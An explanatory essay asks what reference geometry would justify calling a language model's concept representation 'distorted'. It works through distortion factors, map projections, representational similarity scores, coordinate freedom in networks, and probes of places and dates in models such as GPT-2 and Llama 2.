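# Against what standard would a model's concept representation count as distorted?

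## What does it mean to say that a representation is distorted?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point. The points for related words often form a recognisable shape. Dates of the year lie roughly on a loop, with late December next to early January, and the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve. These shapes are seldom neat. The loop buckles, the curve bends, and in at least one model the 1990s take up more of the curve than the 1900s do. Some researchers call such shapes distorted, which implies a comparison with a correct arrangement. For most concepts, nobody has settled what that arrangement would be.

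### How a word becomes a point

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector and transforms the result. After a few layers, the vector at "orange" in "she painted the door orange" therefore differs from the one in "she peeled the orange", although both began as the same list. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations. A representation is the vector of activations that a model produces for an input at a given layer and token position. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers, so each representation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

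A single point has no shape, so to study a domain such as the months, a researcher feeds the model one or more inputs for each member and records the vector at the same layer and position each time. The concept representation is the resulting set of points, together with the distances between them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) built several such representations in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. To represent colours, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers, and gave it prompts that stated an object's colour and then asked for it. The points formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. To represent years, they took activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations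 into separate components, to isolate the part that varied with the year.

A metric space is a set of things with a distance between every pair, subject to a few rules. The distance from a thing to itself is zero, and the distance between two different things is positive. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. A detour through a third thing is never shorter than the direct route, a rule known as the triangle inequality. The things can be something other than places, such as proteins. Linial's *Finite Metric Spaces* describes a metric space of about half a million proteins, the number at the time of writing, in which standard programs compute the distance between any two from their amino-acid sequences.

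Modell and colleagues use this notion to define what a model represents. They call a concept that an input can express a feature. Each feature is a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between them. If the feature is either present or absent, the set has one member. If it is a hierarchy of categories, the distance runs along the branches of a tree. For the date, the set is a circle of 365 days, and the distance between two dates is the number of days between them, going the shorter way around.

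Nothing in this definition fixes where the distance comes from. The researcher supplies it. Modell and colleagues put forward the circle of days, the colour wheel and the plain difference between two years as conjectures, on the strength of how people ordinarily think about dates, colours and years, and then tested the model's points against each. They concede that for a domain like emotions it could be difficult even to find a reasonable distance to start from. A set of distances that someone treats as correct when judging a representation is a reference geometry. (The researcher also has to choose how to measure distance between the model's own points.)

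### Stretch and the distortion factor

For any pair of items, the stretch is their distance in the representation divided by their distance in the reference. If every pair has the same stretch, the representation is a scale model of the reference and differs from it only in the unit of length. The distortion factor measures the departure from this ideal:

distortion factor = largest stretch ÷ smallest stretch, taken over all pairs

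A factor of 1 means that the representation is faithful up to overall scale. Linial uses this definition and also calls a uniform enlargement an isometry, the term for a mapping that preserves all distances. He notes that the conventional definition is a little stricter than his.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie in that order on a straight road. The distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 1, and from A to C is 2. Someone draws them as the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.

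| Pair | Distance on the road | Distance in the drawing | Stretch | Stretch with the roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The largest stretch is 1 and the smallest is 1/2, so the distortion factor is 2. Enlarging the triangle does not change this factor. With sides of length 5, for example, the stretches are 5, 5 and 2.5.

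The last column treats the triangle as the reference and the road as the representation. Now the largest stretch is 2, the smallest is 1, and the factor is again 2. The factor is the same in both directions for any two sets of distances, because swapping the sides turns every stretch into its inverse. The pair with the largest stretch becomes the pair with the smallest, and the quotient stays the same. *Speed of random walks, isoperimetry and compression of finitely generated groups* (2015) gives the factor as the largest stretch multiplied by the largest inverse stretch, so swapping the sides only swaps the two terms.

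A factor of 2 shows that the road and the triangle disagree, but not which one is wrong. The triangle seems obviously wrong only because everyone trusts the surveyor over the person who drew it. If we wanted to represent bus fares instead, and the company charged the same fare between any two towns, the triangle would be exactly right and the straight road would be distorted. The geometry is the same in both cases, so which one counts as distorted depends on which one people have agreed to trust.

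How distorted a representation appears can depend heavily on the reference chosen, as the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small show. Modell and colleagues first compared distances along the model's curve with the number of years between dates. These did not match, because recent years lay further apart on the curve than early ones. They then used a reference in which each year's position is the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when OpenAI released the model. The correlation with this reference was 0.99. On the logarithmic scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. If the curve followed that scale exactly, the same curve would have a distortion factor of 1 against the logarithmic reference and about 5.8 against the plain one. The good fit does not make the logarithmic scale the right standard, though. Modell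 and colleagues turned to it after the plain scale had failed, so the 0.99 is best read as a compact description of what the model does.

### What flat maps show about distortion

The distortion in the drawing of the three towns was avoidable, since a straight line would have reproduced the distances perfectly. Linial points out that any metric space of three points fits into the plane without distortion. Other sets of distances, such as those on the surface of the Earth, cannot be reproduced on a flat sheet. Every point on the equator lies about 10,000 km from the North Pole, and the equator is about 40,000 km long. On a flat sheet, a circle with a radius of 10,000 km has a circumference of about 62,800 km. To keep the distances to the pole, a mapmaker must therefore stretch the equator by more than half. Keeping the equator at its true length would shrink the distances to the pole.

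By choosing a projection, which is a rule for transferring the globe to a flat surface, a mapmaker chooses which kinds of error the map will have. According to the United States Geological Survey's *How are different map projections used?*, a flat map can show one or more of true directions, distances, areas and shapes, but never all of them. Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei (2021), in *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel*, measure the errors in shape, area and distance. They imagine tiny circles scattered over the globe, each of which becomes an ellipse on the map. The shape error grows as the ellipses become more elongated, and the area error grows as their sizes become more unequal. For the distance error, they compare the distances between random pairs of points on the map and on the globe. All three scores are averages of logarithms, and a score of 0 means no error.

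| Projection | Shape error | Area error | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercator | 0 | 0.84 | 0.440 |
| Eckert IV | 0.70 | 0 | 0.390 |
| Winkel Tripel | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.374 |

Gerardus Mercator designed his projection in 1569 so that navigators could plot a constant compass course as a straight line. It preserves small shapes, but its areas are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3. The Eckert IV projection preserves areas but distorts shapes. The Winkel Tripel distorts both, but has the smallest distance error of the three. Which of these maps counts as distorted depends on which property matters.

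On 4 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly voted 164 to 1, with six abstentions, to encourage the use of the Equal Earth projection in place of Mercator, according to Fortune's *U.N. General Assembly endorses a new world map* (2026). On a Mercator map Greenland looks about as large as Africa, which is 14 times larger. The resolution recommends equal-area maps when relative size matters and does not ban Mercator, as Global Issues' *UN tells the world* (2026) explains. The foreign minister of Togo, which led the negotiations for the African group, acknowledged that Mercator's map is useful at sea. The United States objected to the political programme it saw behind the text. Equal Earth distorts too, since every equal-area map gets shapes more or less wrong. The majority had decided that area should take precedence on a classroom wall, and the measurements themselves were not in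 dispute.

Everyone judges a map's distortion against the same globe, but there is no agreed reference for a model's representation of colours or months. People can therefore disagree about the reference as well as the distortion.

Maps also show a weakness of the distortion factor. Most world maps cut the globe along the 180° meridian, so two ships a kilometre apart on either side of that line appear at opposite edges of the map. As the ships move closer together, the stretch for that pair grows without limit, which makes the distortion factor of all such maps infinite. Cartographers prefer averages because the factor depends only on the two most extreme pairs. *Map Projections Minimizing Distance Errors*, for example, compares projections over 30 million random pairs of points. For twelve months or seven weekdays, the factor is finite as long as no two members share a point, but one badly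 placed member can still determine it.

A model has hundreds of dimensions to work with, where a mapmaker has two, but even then some distortion is sometimes unavoidable. Linial's smallest example is a star of four points, with a centre at distance 1 from each of three tips and the tips at distance 2 from one another. The distance between any two tips equals the route through the centre, so if distances are measured in straight lines, the centre must lie exactly midway between every two tips. That forces all four points onto one line, where three tips cannot all be at distance 2 from each other. The least distorted arrangement is flat, with the tips 120° apart around the centre, and has a distortion factor of about 1.15. A tiny taxonomy has the same structure if "fruit" is one step from "apple", "pear" and "plum", and those three are two steps from one another. No model could reproduce it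 exactly in straight-line distances, however many dimensions it had. It is therefore worth computing the lowest factor that any arrangement could reach before attributing a measured factor to a fault in the model. Linial describes an efficient method for doing this.

### What a representation can preserve

Exact distances are a lot to ask for, and a representation that misses them may still preserve something weaker.

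The weakest property is connectedness, which requires that whatever forms one piece in the reference forms one piece in the representation, and that a loop remains a loop. Modell and colleagues derive this by assuming that a concept's values and the model's points match one to one and continuously. Such a matching preserves separate pieces, holes and branching points, but can change lengths. A representation that laid the days of the year along an open line, with 31 December at the far end from 1 January, would fail, just as a world map fails when it is cut at the 180° meridian. If the twelve months are treated as separate items, any twelve distinct points satisfy the condition, so researchers make it more informative by joining each point to its nearest neighbours and examining the resulting network.

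The next property is the preservation of neighbours, which means that the items closest to each other in the reference are also closest in the representation. A loop of months can lose this property and still be a loop. If it is pinched in the middle like an hourglass, March may end up closer to September than to April.

Preserving the order of distances is an even stricter requirement. If one pair is further apart than another in the reference, it must also be further apart in the representation. A right-angled triangle with sides 1, 1 and 1.41 meets this requirement for the three towns because A and C are still the pair furthest apart, even though the distortion factor is 1.41. The equilateral triangle does not meet it, because all three distances are equal.

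The last and strongest property is preserving distances up to scale, which corresponds to a distortion factor of 1. A representation with this property also has all the weaker ones.

GPT-2 small's representation of years meets the weaker standards but not the stricter ones. Modell and colleagues found that the order of the points along the curve agreed almost perfectly with the calendar (a rank correlation above 0.99 by one measure and 0.97 by another). A curve that followed their logarithmic scale exactly would also keep each year's two nearest neighbours. But it would not rank the distances between years as the calendar does, because the five years from 1994 to 1999 would take up more of the curve than the ten years from 1900 to 1910. The representation would therefore count as faithful if only the order of the years mattered, but not if the lengths of time between them mattered too.

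### Distortion, missing information and false statements

A representation can be distorted without losing information. A reader who knows Mercator's formula can calculate the true area of Greenland from his map, and anyone who knew that a model placed years on a logarithmic scale could convert the positions back into dates. Information is lost when different things become indistinguishable, as when red and green come out as the same grey in a black-and-white photograph. In a concept representation, this happens when two members share one point. Their stretch is then zero, and the distortion factor has no finite value. A representation can also lack information without being distorted. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle would have no distortion relative to an evenly spaced year, but they might not encode how many days each month has.

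A representation can be distorted without stating anything false. A Mercator map exaggerates Greenland's size relative to Africa's, but it contains no statement that Greenland is larger. A model could print that false statement however its points were arranged. Someone who reads areas off the map may form a false belief, but a navigator who reads off compass courses will not. Similarly, the 1990s take up more length than other decades in GPT-2 small's representation, but this is not a claim that the decade lasted longer. Whether uneven spacing leads a model to make mistakes is an empirical question, and answering it requires looking at what the model does with the spacing.

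Several reference geometries could plausibly serve as the standard for a model's concepts. The most obvious is the structure of the world. Others are the statistics of the model's training text, people's similarity judgments, the geometry of another model, and the common geometry towards which some researchers believe many models are converging. We could also judge a representation by how the model uses it, without any outside reference.

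## What must be settled about the model's own distances before any comparison?

A stretch is the distance in the model divided by the reference distance, and both depend on the researcher's choices. To obtain the distance in the model, a researcher has to pick a layer, a token, a prompt, a part of the space and a rule for measuring distance. Each choice can change the shape the concepts form. In the same model, the seven weekdays can form a ring in calendar order, a ring in an order someone has just made up, or a tree.

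### Layer, token and prompt

In *Context Is King* (2026), David and Fomin told eight language models that the calendar had changed and that a scrambled order of the weekdays was now the only valid one. They then asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. For each day, they took the vector at the last token of the prompt, at a layer three quarters of the way through the network, and averaged it over 36 versions of the question to get one point per day.

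They compared these points with the normal week and with the scrambled one by representational similarity analysis (RSA). To carry out an RSA, a researcher lists the dissimilarity of every pair of items in one geometry, does the same for the other, and correlates the two lists. On the reference side, David and Fomin counted steps around the ring. On the model's side, they subtracted the average of all the points from each one and took 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two of the resulting vectors. They correlated ranks, so 1 means that both lists put the pairs in the same order. These are their averages over ten scrambles for Gemma-31B, the largest of the Google models they tested:

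| Concept | Match with the stated order | Match with the normal order |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Months | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Clock hours | 0.82 | −0.05 |

Without any rule in the prompt, the normal order scored about 0.6 to 0.8 for these concepts. A rule could also change the kind of shape the concepts formed. When David and Fomin declared some weekdays to be the parents of others, the seven days were arranged by their depth in the family tree instead of in a ring.

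The result depends on which token the vectors come from. At the token for the day itself, the points still followed the normal week, and the stated order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. Two researchers could therefore run the same prompt through the same model and report opposite findings, one from the word "Monday" and the other from the final token. David and Fomin defend the final token because the model computes its next word from the vector there. The stated order also appeared when the prompt only mentioned the day or placed it in a short story, which suggests that this vector holds more than the answer the model is about to give.

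The result also depends on the layer and the model. The match with the stated order was close to zero or erratic in the early and middle layers, then rose to a plateau in the upper layers. Alibaba's Qwen-27B scored 0.80 at the chosen layer and 0.91 at its best layer. The smaller Qwen-9B still represented the days in their normal order despite the rule, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly represented the stated order (0.08).

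Context changes where a model places a concept, even when no rule contradicts what the model has learned. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others, which drew attention to properties such as how the word's referent looks or sounds, or the feelings it evokes. They recorded the vector at the word and subtracted the neutral version from each of the others. The resulting movements differed from word to word. Across their models, the most important single direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in these movements. If a sentence had moved every word by the same amount in the same direction, all straight-line distances between words would have stayed the same.

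Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and abstract words deviated further from the average direction than concrete ones did (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 for concreteness). These modest correlations make it unlikely that the differences are just noise. Averaging over many prompts gives a more stable set of points, but their positions then depend on the mixture of prompts. A claim about the geometry of the months in a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt or mixture of prompts used.

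### Which part of the space

The vector for "March" also carries information about grammar, the surrounding sentence and much else. Researchers usually try to isolate the part about the concept, often by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They keep the first few directions and drop the rest.

Reducing the number of dimensions can decide the outcome of the comparison. Modell and colleagues had to do this before the distances between their text embeddings matched a simple reference like the yearly cycle. The usual justification is that the dropped directions contain noise, but they often found clear structure there. They suspect that similarity in the model depends on more than position in the yearly cycle. Dropping too many directions also hides structure. Earlier two-dimensional plots of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B showed fairly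 tidy circles, but Modell and colleagues found that the points also move up and down along a third dimension.

The apparent effect of context may also depend on which directions are examined. C. F. Park and colleagues (2025) taught models a new arrangement of the weekdays through examples, without stating a rule. According to David and Fomin's discussion of that experiment, the old ring remained in the strongest directions and the new arrangement appeared only in weaker ones. Anyone who looked only at the strongest directions would have concluded that context made no difference.

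Researchers have not settled on a list of shapes to look for. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of recovering a concept such as animals, countries or years from a model's activations. The candidates included a single direction, a flat subspace, a mixture of clouds and a curve. To test each shape, they drew points from it, inserted them into the model and checked whether the resulting text was about the concept and covered its full range. Flat subspaces that were free to lie away from the origin did better than single directions and subspaces through the origin, mostly because of their position. Curves were competitive for the ordered concepts to which they applied. These results are evidence about which shapes steer a model well, but a shape can do that without having the right internal distances.

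### Straight lines, angles and paths

The Euclidean distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, measured from the origin. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores the vectors' lengths but depends on where the origin is, so shifting all points by the same vector can change every cosine while leaving every Euclidean distance the same. In many models the vectors share a large component, which makes them all look similar to each other, so David and Fomin subtracted the average first.

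We can also measure distance by the length of the shortest path that stays on the representation manifold, the curve or surface on which a concept's points lie. This choice can change whether a representation counts as distorted. Suppose a model placed the twelve months at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, and the reference distance is the number of months between two dates, going the shorter way round. In a straight line, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months are 2 apart. The stretch is therefore 0.52 per month for neighbouring months and 0.33 per month for opposite ones, which gives a distortion factor of 1.55. Along the circle, opposite months are exactly six times as far apart as neighbouring ones, so the factor is 1.

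Modell and colleagues proved a theorem that explains when path length is the right thing to measure. Let d be the distance between two values of a concept, and scale all of the model's vectors to length 1. Their assumption is that for values close together, the cosine similarity of the two vectors depends only on d and falls as d grows:

cosine similarity = g(d²), where the slope g′(0) is negative

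Theorem 1 then states that for any path through the concept and the corresponding path on the manifold,

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

The factor in front is the same for every path, so it only sets the unit of length. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Over a tiny step the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Any longer path is a sum of tiny steps, so the same factor applies to its length. The theorem doesn't restrict the cosine of values that lie far apart or how the manifold bends.

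To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the network between points. For the dates of the year, route length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates, although the cosines of distant dates did not fit the calendar. The method is fragile because one false link across a bend can make many routes too short, and researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

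The theorem does not determine which distance on the concept is correct. Almost any smooth curve satisfies the assumption very closely if we define d as length along that curve. The result for dates is informative because Modell and colleagues took the calendar distance from outside the model.

### The same behaviour with other distances

Suppose that a model holds two words at (1, 0) and (1, 1), and that the next layer computes 2 times the first coordinate plus 3 times the second. The layer gets 2 from the first word and 5 from the second. Now stretch the first axis tenfold and divide the first weight by ten, so that the layer computes 0.2 times the first coordinate plus 3 times the second. The points are (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the results are again 2 and 5. Nothing that the model does afterwards can differ. The distances have changed, though:

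| Hidden space | Points | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| First axis stretched tenfold | (10, 0) and (10, 1) | 0.995 | 1 |
| Second axis stretched tenfold | (1, 0) and (1, 10) | 0.10 | 10 |

The cosine similarity of the two words is close to 1 in one version and close to 0 in another. In general, for any invertible matrix D, we can replace a hidden vector h with Dh and the next weight matrix W with WD⁻¹ without changing their product, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

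A tenfold stretch can produce a distortion factor of up to 10 between the old geometry and the new, and because the stretch has no upper limit, neither does the factor. The problem is worse with few items and many dimensions. If none of the twelve months' vectors is a weighted sum of the others, some invertible matrix maps them to any other twelve vectors with that property. We could therefore bring the months arbitrarily close to a perfect ring, or to a scrambled one, and adjust the next matrix to compensate. Path lengths are also affected. If a perfect circle of months is stretched tenfold along one axis, some neighbouring months end up 3.5 times as far apart as others.

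Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such changes to two small trained image classifiers. In a network for handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same (a Jaccard similarity of 0.72 between the lists before and after). In a network for photographs, a more uneven stretch changed the single nearest neighbour for 37 percent of the images.

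Cain's experiments prove that behaviour does not determine the distances. He inserted the matrices by hand, so the experiments do not show that training produces such stretched versions. He also did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### What training and architecture restrict

Transformers leave less freedom to change coordinates than a plain stack of matrices does. In many of them, a layer divides each vector by a measure of its length before using it. The tenfold stretch of the first axis makes (1, 0) 10 times longer but (1, 1) only about 7 times longer, so after this division no single matrix can undo the stretch for all vectors. The next matrix can still undo a rotation, because rotations preserve lengths, and rotations don't change distances or angles anyway. Normalisation therefore removes much of the problem for the residual stream, the main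 vector that passes from layer to layer.

The same freedom exists in attention. To decide which earlier tokens to draw on, a transformer multiplies a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that in standard attention we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys without changing the products. What the model computes therefore doesn't determine the angle between two keys. A common way of encoding word positions reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Yao and colleagues mention a memory-saving method that discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

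Training also imposes restrictions through regularisation, a penalty on large numbers. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out its effect for a simple recommender system. The system has a vector for each user and each item, and it predicts a user's interest in an item from the product of their vectors. We can stretch one coordinate for all users and shrink it by the same factor for all items without changing any prediction. If the penalty applies only to the products, this leaves the penalty unchanged too, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one case that Steck and colleagues constructed, every item had a similarity of zero to every other item. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in neural networks, the solution is unique apart from rotations.

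Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique similarities produced by the second penalty are the most meaningful ones. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but their derivations cover only linear models.

One could reply that a trained model is one particular set of weights, and that the distances inside it are plain facts. Yao and colleagues accept this. They add that a researcher who wants to say something more general should show that the geometry recurs when the same model is trained again from a different random start. I think this is the right way to read most measured distortions: as facts about a trained network, which its behaviour alone would not have revealed. (Distances defined by the model's outputs would avoid the problem, but they answer a different question.)

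### An inner product chosen by meaning

At the last step, a language model takes the dot product of its final vector with each token's vector and converts the results into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the token vectors can be transformed by any invertible matrix without changing these probabilities, as long as the final vector is transformed by the inverse transpose of that matrix.

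Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed using meaning to choose the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. Under their causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it describes, are at right angles. In practice, they whiten the token vectors by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. An advantage of whitening is that if someone stretches the token vectors first, it undoes the stretch and leaves only a rotation.

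It also has a drawback. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong and colleagues, 2025) notes that an inner product that puts everything at right angles to everything else would also satisfy the definition, and that whitening comes close to this. The paper re-examines a follow-up paper by Park and others, which had reported two patterns in the whitened space of the model Gemma-2B. The direction for "animal" was at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and sibling categories formed the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron.

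Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on material that should not show these patterns. The directions for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect them to be opposite. Five nonsense categories, filled with unrelated objects, formed a simplex. Animal categories also formed one when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. High dimensionality explains much of this. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and a handful of random points almost always form the corners of a simplex.

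Park and others have since added controls. A category shares words with the larger category that contains it, and this overlap alone can produce right angles, even in a shuffled vocabulary. When they estimated the two categories from separate words, the right angles disappeared in the shuffled vocabulary but remained in the real one. The hierarchy may therefore affect the model's geometry, but the original pictures could not have shown this. Any claim about the shape of a concept needs the same analysis repeated on untrained weights, shuffled labels and made-up categories, with separate data for categories that overlap.

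Another option is to fit the weighting of the dimensions to the reference. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested this with expressions for physical measurements. Cosine similarity, which weights every dimension equally, had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with the physical relations. On expressions held out from the fit, a fitted weighting raised the average to 0.36 and one model's correlation from 0.36 to 0.48. Such a fit shows whether the information is present, but it cannot show that the original distances were right, because the new distances were fitted to the reference.

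### Scores for comparing two geometries

A researcher can compare the two sets of distances using the distortion factor or representational similarity analysis (RSA). Rank-based RSA gives the same result after rotation, uniform enlargement or any other change that keeps the pairs of concepts in the same order from most to least alike.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarity matrices. For each representation, the researcher subtracts the average vector and multiplies every pair of the resulting vectors, which gives a table K for one representation and L for the other. Then

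CKA = sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation, shifts and uniform enlargement, and items far from the centre count the most.

To compute the Procrustes distance, the researcher shifts, rotates and, if necessary, reflects one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared remaining gaps. It ignores position and orientation, but it ignores size only if the researcher first scales both sets to the same size.

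The three towns on a straight road, at distances of 1, 1 and 2, show how much these scores can disagree:

| Drawing compared with the road | Distortion factor | RSA (ranks) | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, five times larger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.66 |
| Right-angled triangle, sides 1, 1 and 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Equilateral triangle, sides of 1 | 2 | undefined | 0.71 | 1.00 |

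The perfect scale model has the worst Procrustes distance of the three, and the right-angled triangle has the best possible RSA score. The equilateral triangle has no RSA score because its distances are all equal and so can't be ranked.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of each item's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. It is unaffected by any change that leaves the lists of neighbours intact. If the ring of months is cut between December and January and laid out as a straight line, only those two months lose a neighbour when k = 2, so the overlap is still 0.92. But the distance between them grows from 1 to 11, so the distortion factor is 11.

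Stretching the hidden space unevenly can change all of these scores. It does not affect canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions in two representations. But when there are at least as many dimensions as items, this method can usually match any two sets of points perfectly, which is the weakness the twelve months illustrated.

A score must also be compared with a chance level, which depends on the number of items and, when two models are compared, on their width and depth. Hu and colleagues shuffled the pairing of items between two models 200 times and counted only the part of a score above nearly all the shuffled scores. Seven weekdays have only 5,040 possible orders, so David and Fomin could test every one, and they found that the order stated in the prompt fitted the model's geometry best.

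## Can the structure of the world be the standard?

For some concepts, the obvious reference geometry is the arrangement of the things themselves. Two cities are a certain number of kilometres apart, and two events a certain number of years apart, however people write or think about them. We can measure these distances without judging how similar the cities or events seem. Places and dates are therefore the best case for using the world as the standard.

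### Reading places and dates from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines with their dates. They fed each name to Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the vector at the name's last token. Then they fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to the known latitude, longitude or date, and tested the probe on names they had not used to fit it.

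The probes' score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that their predictions account for. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.835 |
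| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Replacing the formula with a small neural network hardly improved the scores. Even the best score corresponds to a typical error of about 30 percent of the coordinates' standard deviation, but the predicted points still form a recognisable map of the world.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. The model might record only which country a place is in, using a separate direction for each country, with all these directions at right angles. The probe could then give the direction for France a weight equal to France's latitude, and do the same for every other country. It would put each place at the centre of its country and score well, but the map would exist only in the probe's weights. In the model itself, any two countries would be equally far apart. Tokyo is about 11 times as far from Paris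 as Berlin is, so the distortion factor would be at least 11.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one whole country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, the error was the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a spatial arrangement of its own, which the probe converts into human coordinates, but they concede that a hierarchy of regional yes-or-no features could also explain the result. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised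 the error for dates only from 0.115 to 0.119.

### Why a good probe doesn't show that distances are right

A probe can read a coordinate perfectly from a representation whose distances are badly wrong. Suppose three towns lie on a straight road at kilometres 0, 1 and 2, and a model represents them as (0, 0), (1, 10) and (2, 0). A probe that reads only the first number gets every position right. But in the representation, the middle town is about 10 units from each of the outer towns, which are only 2 units apart. The three distances are stretched by factors of about 10, 10 and 1, so the distortion factor is about 10.

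A linear probe can also score an accurate representation lower than a flat map, because latitude and longitude themselves form a flat map, cut along the 180° meridian. If a model placed the towns on the equator in a perfect circle, two towns on either side of that meridian would be neighbours, as they are in the world, but their longitudes would be almost 180 and almost −180. No weighted sum of positions on the circle can reproduce that jump. For towns spread evenly around the equator, the best possible linear probe for longitude has an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. The effect is smaller for real cities, since few of them are near the 180° meridian.

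A newer method learns from the data which functions of location can be read from a model's activations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) applied it to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 17,381 American places from Gurnee and Tegmark's collection. The best-predicted function was easier to read from the activations than latitude or longitude. When Modell recombined 32 such functions so that each was close to zero in most places, many of the resulting functions singled out individual states.

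A flat map could not produce this result. A weighted sum of latitude and longitude increases steadily in one direction, so it can't be high in Kansas and low in all the states around it. The sheet of American places must therefore bend through many dimensions. Bending doesn't change path lengths along the sheet, so testing whether it is also stretched would require comparing those lengths with kilometres, as Modell and colleagues compared path lengths with days for the dates of the year.

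### Does longitude form a loop?

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same information in the embeddings that companies sell access to, without using any internal activations. They chose a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as very northern and very southern places, and summed the differences between each pair's vectors to get an axis. They then scored other texts by the cosine between each text's vector and that axis.

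Kendall's τ measures how well the resulting order matches the true one. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For landmarks around the world, Google's text-embedding-004 scored 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are everyday words.

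To test whether longitude closes into a loop, Feuerstein and colleagues split the world's large cities into three arcs running eastwards:

| Arc | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 |

The last arc has the best score even though it crosses the 180° meridian, where longitude values jump from positive to negative. The paper suggests that the model may represent longitude as a circle.

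The scores are weaker evidence of a ring than they seem. If an embedding only separated the western half of an arc from the eastern half and scrambled the cities within each half, τ would still be about 0.5. The arc from Budapest to Tokyo scores below that, but the other two score above it, so the model must order their cities more finely. Even so, each score only measures order along a straight axis, and three correctly ordered arcs need not join into a ring. A better test would link each city to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and check whether a path along those links goes around the world.

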